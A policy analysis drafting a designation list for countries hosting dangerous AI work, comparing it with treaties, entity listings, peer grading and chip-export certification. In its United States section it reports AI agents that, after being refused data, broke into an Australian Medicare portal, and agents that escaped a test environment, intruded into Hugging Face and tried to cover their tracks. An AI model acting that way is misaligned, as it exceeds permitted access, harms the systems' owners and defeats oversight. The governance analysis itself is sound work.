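Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their non-proliferation plan is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. They want governments to treat advanced chips somewhat like nuclear weapons material, by recording where the chips are and stopping smuggling. They think the United States and China could agree on this, as rival powers have agreed to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists.

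"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on deterrence for rival states. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others could sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Rivals would judge each state by its conduct, but they would rely on their own intelligence to do so. With a formal list, a government at least knows what it is accused of and has a way to be removed, whereas a state under this threat might learn that it had been judged only when it was attacked.

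Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and verify the limits by tracking chips. Because a single project outside the coalition could still create superintelligence, members could also act against dangerous AI development in a state that had never joined. Their responses could escalate from trade restrictions to disabling the facilities.

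The draft treaty has a clearer trigger than the terrorism list because it uses a measurable quantity, the amount of computing used to train a model. But it is the least politically feasible option at present, since it would require the United States and China to judge hosts together. The researchers say the political will does not yet exist. A treaty also does not normally bind a state that has not accepted it, so using force against such a state would need another legal justification, such as self-defence or a UN Security Council decision.

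### Alliances, laws and conduct

| Measure | Status | What decides how a country is treated |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded November 2026, never enforced | Its alliances, or an existing arms embargo |
| Five-country licence rule | In force | Risk on its territory; its conduct counts when BIS reviews a licence |
| BIS warning on evasion | Announced November 2026 | Its conduct |
| Remote-access rule | In force | Nothing about the country; the data centre's customers count |
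| AI OVERWATCH Act | Introduced April 2026 | Its rivalry with the United States, or an arms embargo |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Announced March 2026 | Its laws |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Proposal | Its conduct, as rival states see it |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Proposal | Its conduct |

None of these measures is modeled on the terrorism list. The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest in its choice of countries. It covers Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which were all on the list when senators introduced the bill. But it names them directly, along with China and Russia, and omits Syria, which was still on the list at the time.

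## A draft designation list for AI host states, tested on four hosts

Nobody appears to have proposed a list of AI host states modelled on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. This report drafts one below to test where the model works and where it fails. The nearest published design is the treaty text in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It bars each member from permitting AI training above a fixed size anywhere in its jurisdiction, which makes the state responsible for training by private companies there.

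### The draft text

1. The Secretary of State may designate a country whose government has repeatedly supported dangerous AI work, or has repeatedly and knowingly allowed it on territory the government controls.
2. A government knowingly allows the work if it knows of it and consents to it, tolerates it or disregards it. A government that does not require developers to report such work counts as knowing what a report would have told it.
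3. "Government" includes any authority that controls most of a country's territory, whether or not the United States recognises it.
4. "Repeatedly" means at least twice within 24 months.
5. The Secretary must remove a country within 60 days after independent inspectors confirm that the work has stopped or that the government has corrected its failure.

Clause 1 copies the form of the terrorism statutes. Clause 2 starts from the sanctuary wording that lapsed in 2018, which excused a government that did not know about the terrorists on its territory. The same excuse would give an AI host a reason not to check what runs in its data centres, so clause 2 removes it. Clause 3 closes the gap that kept Afghanistan off the terrorism list. Clauses 4 and 5 have no counterpart in the terrorism statutes, which don't say how many times counts as "repeatedly" and don't require the President to remove a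 country from the list.

The draft still has to define dangerous AI work. One definition is based on the amount of computing used to train a system, and the other on what a government does after something goes wrong.

### The compute definition

Under the compute definition, dangerous AI work means training an AI system with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) without agreed safeguards. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, and the total measures the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above the same figure. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would set lower limits, banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²².

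With a numerical threshold, officials don't have to judge how dangerous a system is, but they still have to find out who crossed it. Scher and colleagues would locate chips through supply chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. Finding a large data centre is much easier than knowing what its chips are doing. By Scher and colleagues' figures, an Nvidia H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them at half speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days, and the same data centre could serve ordinary business customers for the rest of the year.

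Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Under their treaty, if the governing council (initially the United States and China) agreed to an inspection, a state would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. A Secretary of State acting alone cannot demand such access. He could treat a refusal as evidence, but states refuse inspections for many reasons, including protecting trade secrets.

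The threshold would also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP run of 2026 with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²³ in 2029. Progress is also uneven. In the same research, the transformer architecture alone accounts for a 7.2-fold saving. Congress would have to let officials lower the threshold without passing a new law each time, and every cut would subject more ordinary companies to it.

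The phrase "agreed safeguards" is a bigger difficulty, because governments have not agreed on any. The closest American text is the accord that President Trump and the leading AI companies signed in September 2026. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee. The internal teams and auditors are to be in place by the end of 2026, and the committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. Every signatory's home country would pass if the Secretary accepted the accord as the standard, but almost no country would if he required something binding.

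### The incident definition

Under the incident definition, dangerous AI work means running AI systems that have caused a serious incident, if the government has not investigated and made the developer correct the cause within 90 days of learning of the incident. Serious incidents would include deaths, large-scale damage, and an AI system breaking into outside computers.

Officials need a dated record of what happened, when the government knew and what it did next, and much of that information becomes public. The definition should also last longer than a compute threshold, because more efficient algorithms don't change what counts as an intrusion.

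Its weakness is that developers control most of the information. AI companies often disclosed the 2026 escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Clause 2 helps a little, because a host without a reporting rule could not plead ignorance.

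Under the incident definition, the word "repeatedly" also means that a state can't be designated until harm has occurred at least twice. That may be tolerable for data theft, but a first incident could be catastrophic.

### The United States

In mid-June 2026 an autonomous OpenAI agent was researching Australian public spending on medicines. After being refused some of the data, it got into an old government portal for Medicare, the public health system, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reported that the data were aggregates with no personal information. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 11 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a generic address that officials check once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays in Canberra too,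 in emails and text messages.

By September, OpenAI's agents had accessed at least four Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal, and another agent had got into a crime research database in New South Wales. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. IBTimes UK reported that investigators found nearly 700 agents had taken part and had tried to cover their tracks.

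It is unclear whether the United States meets the compute definition. American developers passed 10²⁵ FLOP several years ago, so the answer depends on whether a voluntary accord counts as agreed safeguards.

The incident definition is easier to apply. The White House was monitoring the Hugging Face breach by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026), and the ninety days from that date ended on 21 October. During that period the administration signed the accord and set up a task force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, according to *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* (Ekonomist). One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is developing protocols for laboratories to report incidents, but by late November the administration had announced no mandatory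 reporting. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Vice President prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

The draft requires the government to make the developer correct the cause, so a task force and an accord are not enough, though defenders of the administration could call them a response. OpenAI made changes, and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian members of parliament and described new internal measures, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. But OpenAI appears to have made the changes on its own initiative, so the United States probably meets the trigger as the draft is worded.

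It is harder to say who would list the United States. The Secretary of State will not list his own country, so a foreign government with its own list would have to do it. Australia had the best reason to. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the intrusion unacceptable but later described it as minor. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current Australian law and that the police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

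Australia aimed its response at companies. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including mandatory incident reports and a new regulator with the power to fine. His government is also considering a crime of failing to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. It announced no measure against the United States for hosting OpenAI. This is one case, and Australia is a close American ally, but it suggests that victims of an AI incident will act against the developer first.

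If a foreign government listed the United States, the listing would not affect American aid or chip supplies, since the United States gives the aid and its companies design the chips. Only the loss of foreign customers would hurt. A large market such as the European Union could restrict American AI services until the United States passed and enforced a reporting law, which would be the obvious way to get off the list.

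### China

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times their own limit but under half the draft's. Larger Chinese training runs may well exist, but developers publish too little to be sure.

Chinese companies also train models abroad. A company using just under about 750 H100 chips, the limit in BIS's remote-access rule, could still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁵ in about ten months with the chips running at half speed. If the data centre were in Malaysia, the training run would count against both the Chinese and Malaysian governments.

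The incident definition would probably miss China, because no comparable series of Chinese incidents is publicly known. Chinese agents may behave better, or their incidents may not have been disclosed. Chinese rules are hard to judge for a similar reason. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because many instruments in those fields are unpublished, and an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. The paper covers middle powers, but the point applies at least as strongly to great powers.

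Listing China would add little to the arms and technology controls it already faces. China is one of seven countries to which the United States denies arms licences as a matter of policy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026). BIS also presumes denial for most advanced chips. The ban on financial transactions with a listed government would be new, and it could disrupt trade with state-owned companies enough to hurt Americans as well. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, as it did in its 2025 trade dispute with Washington.

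A Secretary of State could list China but has strong reasons not to. Trump and President Xi Jinping have agreed that AI needs safety measures, and a listing would put that agreement at risk. Rubio has not listed China even for wrongful detention, though he has already made the findings he needs to do so. China would also have little reason to seek removal, since the chip controls would remain after the listing ended.

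### A Gulf state with foreign-owned data centres

Suppose a Gulf monarchy like the United Arab Emirates supplies land and cheap power to an American company that trains frontier AI there. The government knows that the data centre exists but probably not what the company or its customers run in it. Under clause 2, the government could not use that ignorance as an excuse unless it required them to report large training runs.

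If the company trained above the threshold without agreed safeguards, both the Gulf state hosting it and the United States, where it has its headquarters, would meet the compute definition. A Secretary who listed only the Gulf state would punish the country that provided the site and excuse the developer's own government.

The incident definition fits this host badly. If agents running in the Gulf broke into a foreign hospital, the local government could seize equipment or cut off the power, but the engineers and most of the records would be in California, so the government could not easily make the developer fix the cause within 90 days.

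Losing aid would not matter to such a state, but losing chips would stop its expansion. It would also worry about foreign banks and about visas for the people who do business there. A list would have the most leverage over this host. The state would also have a clear way to get off the list, by licensing large training runs, requiring customers to declare them and letting inspectors in.

But the United States is unlikely to use that leverage. BIS gave the UAE favourable treatment in July 2026, and a ban on new chips would damage the American companies that own the data centres. Washington did not designate Pakistan when it needed Pakistan as a partner, and it would also have commercial reasons not to designate a Gulf host.

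### A small state that takes in a relocated developer

The fourth host is a hypothetical small country that promises to leave a developer alone if it moves there to escape strict safety rules at home. The danger is plausible, because a developer that can choose among hosts can bargain for weak rules. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue that an American ban on new data centres would push companies to build in countries such as the UAE or China. They work for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They also cite a New Yorker report that in OpenAI's early days Greg Brockman, now its president, suggested playing world powers off against one another, perhaps in a bidding war.

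Here the government has expressly consented, so its knowledge is not in doubt. The problem is the word "repeatedly", because with 10,000 chips the developer could finish one very dangerous training run in under a month, before anyone could show a second violation. The draft should therefore drop "repeatedly" from the compute definition and require only one knowing violation, just as the wrongful detention list requires only one detention.

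Every penalty would hurt a small state more than a rich one, because the small state would need imported chips and foreign banks, and perhaps American aid. Washington would also have few reasons not to list it, as was the case with Sudan in 1993.

After Sudan expelled Osama bin Laden, he became more dangerous in Afghanistan. Scher and colleagues would require any state that leaves their proposed treaty to remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The same condition would suit a state's removal from an AI list, because it would stop the host from sending the whole operation to another country. It would not stop the developer from taking the model weights, and inspectors cannot confirm that every copy has been deleted.

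| | United States | China | Gulf state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute definition | Met unless a voluntary accord counts as safeguards | Unclear; little public evidence | Met if the foreign company trains there without safeguards | Met |
| Incident definition | Probably met | No public evidence | Poor fit; the developer is abroad | Met after a second incident |
| Penalty that would hurt | Loss of foreign customers | Financial ban, which would hurt both sides | Loss of chips | Almost all |
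| Who would list it | No likely candidate | The United States could, but has strong reasons not to | The United States could, but is unlikely to | The United States |
| Way off | A reporting law that it enforces | Unclear, and worth little to China | Licensing and inspection of large runs | Remove or disable the chips |

### Why the lawsuits would not carry over

Congress could attach the terrorism exception to the new list, as it did to the old one, but this would achieve little because most frontier developers are private companies, which have no sovereign immunity. Anyone with a claim against OpenAI, for example, can already sue it.

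That leaves claims against the host government, which require that its own officials or agents committed the act or gave material support for it. A government does neither by issuing a building permit or failing to regulate. Congress could extend "material support" to cover subsidised land or electricity, but most countries that want a data centre offer similar subsidies, including to careful developers. Where a government invests in a developer, American law already lets people sue that government over commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States.

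The harm may not fit either, since the agent that entered the Medicare portal copied statistics and injured nobody. After a disaster, a court would still have to decide whether the host's conduct caused it, given that the developer wrote the software and perhaps nobody intended the result.

The United States also has the most to lose if other governments copy the law and their courts hear claims against it, because it is home to more frontier developers than any other country. President Obama gave a similar warning when he vetoed JASTA.

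### The case for a list

A host list would work through the host government, which controls the land, electricity, police and borders. A developer can change its name or owner in a week, but its chips stay in one place, and only the local authorities can walk in and turn them off. Governments do respond to threats from Washington. Pakistan acted within weeks of the 1993 warning, and Singapore offered help the day after BIS imposed its new licence rule.

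The penalties also exist already, since the Commerce Department licenses advanced chips by country. A designation could change a host's status without a new enforcement agency. The label would add public stigma. Rubio's reluctance to label China, even when the label would have almost no practical consequences, is good evidence that governments take labels seriously.

Finally, a list can set out in advance how a government gets removed from it. A host facing an undeclared chip restriction has to guess what would satisfy Washington. Under clause 5, it would know the conditions and could demand removal once it had met them. Scher and colleagues want a similar rule for the harshest measures in their treaty. A state acting against a dangerous project would have to publish the conditions under which it would stop, and stop once they were met.

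Removing an AI host from the list would have to lift every penalty. Syria came off the terrorism list in August 2026, but the State Department lifted its policy of denying Syria arms licences only on 1 October. The department also had to waive restrictions under a law on chemical and biological weapons. Trump did not make Syria eligible for military aid until 20 November, according to Jewish Insider's *Trump clears Syria to receive U.S. military assistance* (2026). If an AI host disabled its chips and then waited three more months for relief, other hosts would have less reason to comply.

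### The case against

Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China. The Secretary of State will not list the United States and has strong reasons not to list China. A list that omits both would leave most of the danger in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so pressure on minor hosts would gain even less time.

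Selective use would also do damage, because an American list that named a small state for something American companies do at home would look like protection for those companies. Governments have already complained that the terrorism list is used selectively, but terrorism is at least a crime almost everywhere. Training a large model is legal in most countries, and many of them hope to attract it.

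A listed state could retaliate or turn to another supplier. If it bought chips from China, the main penalty would weaken and China would gain a host that no longer responded to US pressure. The risk is greatest for a rich host with cheap energy, which is also the kind of host on which the penalty would otherwise work best.

The threat of listing may also encourage secrecy, because the incident definition depends on developers and governments admitting what went wrong. If two admissions in 24 months can get a country listed, officials have a reason to discourage the second. Australia is trying the opposite approach, under which companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report on time. A host list would need a similar rule that no government can be listed for an incident it disclosed and acted on.

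Better drafting could answer some of these objections, but not the absence of the great powers from the list. The strongest remaining argument for the list is that it might stop developers from escaping to a fourth kind of host once the major powers have adopted serious rules of their own. Until then, a developer has little reason to leave.

### Entity listing

An entity listing puts export controls or sanctions on a named company. BIS could cut off chips to a reckless foreign developer, or to the data centre it rents, without accusing the host government or having to prove what a minister knew. It could also act quickly against several companies in different countries at once.

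Australia's planned rules would also hold the company responsible. But a developer can set up a new company or rent through an intermediary, and officials may disagree about whom to name, as they did over Megaspeed. Entity listings restrict exports to foreign buyers, so they do little to companies at home. They would not reach OpenAI, whose agents caused both the Hugging Face and the Medicare incidents, and a host that welcomed a listed company would suffer only indirectly.

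### Peer evaluation

Governments or outside experts could grade every host against published standards, as the FATF does for money laundering. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows what the grades might look like. It sorts countries into tiers, from S down to D, on their rules for AI agents:

- Tier S requires rules on agents and their permissions, human oversight, behaviour that investigators can trace, and regulatory action.
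- Tier A requires agent-specific rules, either permission limits or oversight, and regulatory action.
- Tier B requires only policy arrangements specific to agents.
- Tier C requires some foundation for human oversight, differentiated responsibilities or traceability.
- Tier D is for the rest.

The top two tiers depend on whether a regulator has acted, which guards against giving credit for unenforced laws. A government that relied on voluntary promises would struggle to reach them. The same work assesses whether a country can take part in joint investigations and enforce its rules against foreign AI services, which would have mattered in the Medicare case.

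Such a system could grade the United States, as the FATF has, without calling it a sponsor. Assessors could also update grades every year if they worked from public sources, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* does. But public sources miss secret military work, and checking what happens inside data centres would take visits and time. Grades also can't stop anyone by themselves. The FATF's grades work because banks react to them, and no one yet does the same in AI.

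### Certification as a condition of chip exports

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or individual projects, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. A country might have to adopt both bans to earn certification, so each new member would add to the pressure on those outside.

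This gives a host much the same incentive as a list, without anyone having to accuse it. A state without a certificate has not yet shown that it meets the standard. It does not need to wait for a President to lift a designation, and a Gulf government could start its application today. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without the recognition that a treaty normally requires. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

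Trager and colleagues think a few major players could start an international regime for civilian AI. Their summary, Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, excludes military and intelligence systems, which they expect to need separate rules. That exclusion makes agreement easier but leaves a large gap, since a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

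The first members would also have to certify each other. Certification would be fairer than any American list if the United States had to pass a real test before judging a Gulf state, but other governments would notice if it certified itself based on a voluntary accord. Leahy and Alfour suggest rules that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so at least no country would have to go first.

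| | What it judges | Pressure on a rich host | Can it reach the United States? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft host list | What a government allows | High, if chips are cut off | Only through another country's list | Politics decides who is named |
| Entity listing | A company | Low | No | Companies can change names or move |
| Peer evaluation | A country's rules and their enforcement | Depends on who acts on the grades | Yes | No penalty of its own |
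| Certification | A country's oversight of AI | High, if chip exporters join | Yes, if it accepts the test | Major powers must agree first |

Checking any of this will depend partly on the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that domestic regulators and international inspectorates need quite different things from hardware controls. A regulator can order a company to hand over its records, but inspectors from a rival state need evidence that the host could not have faked.

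The host list and certification both rely on withholding new chips, and neither takes away the chips a country already has. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a host with 10,000 chips when exports stop in 2026 could do with them in 2028 what would have taken 90,000 chips in 2026.
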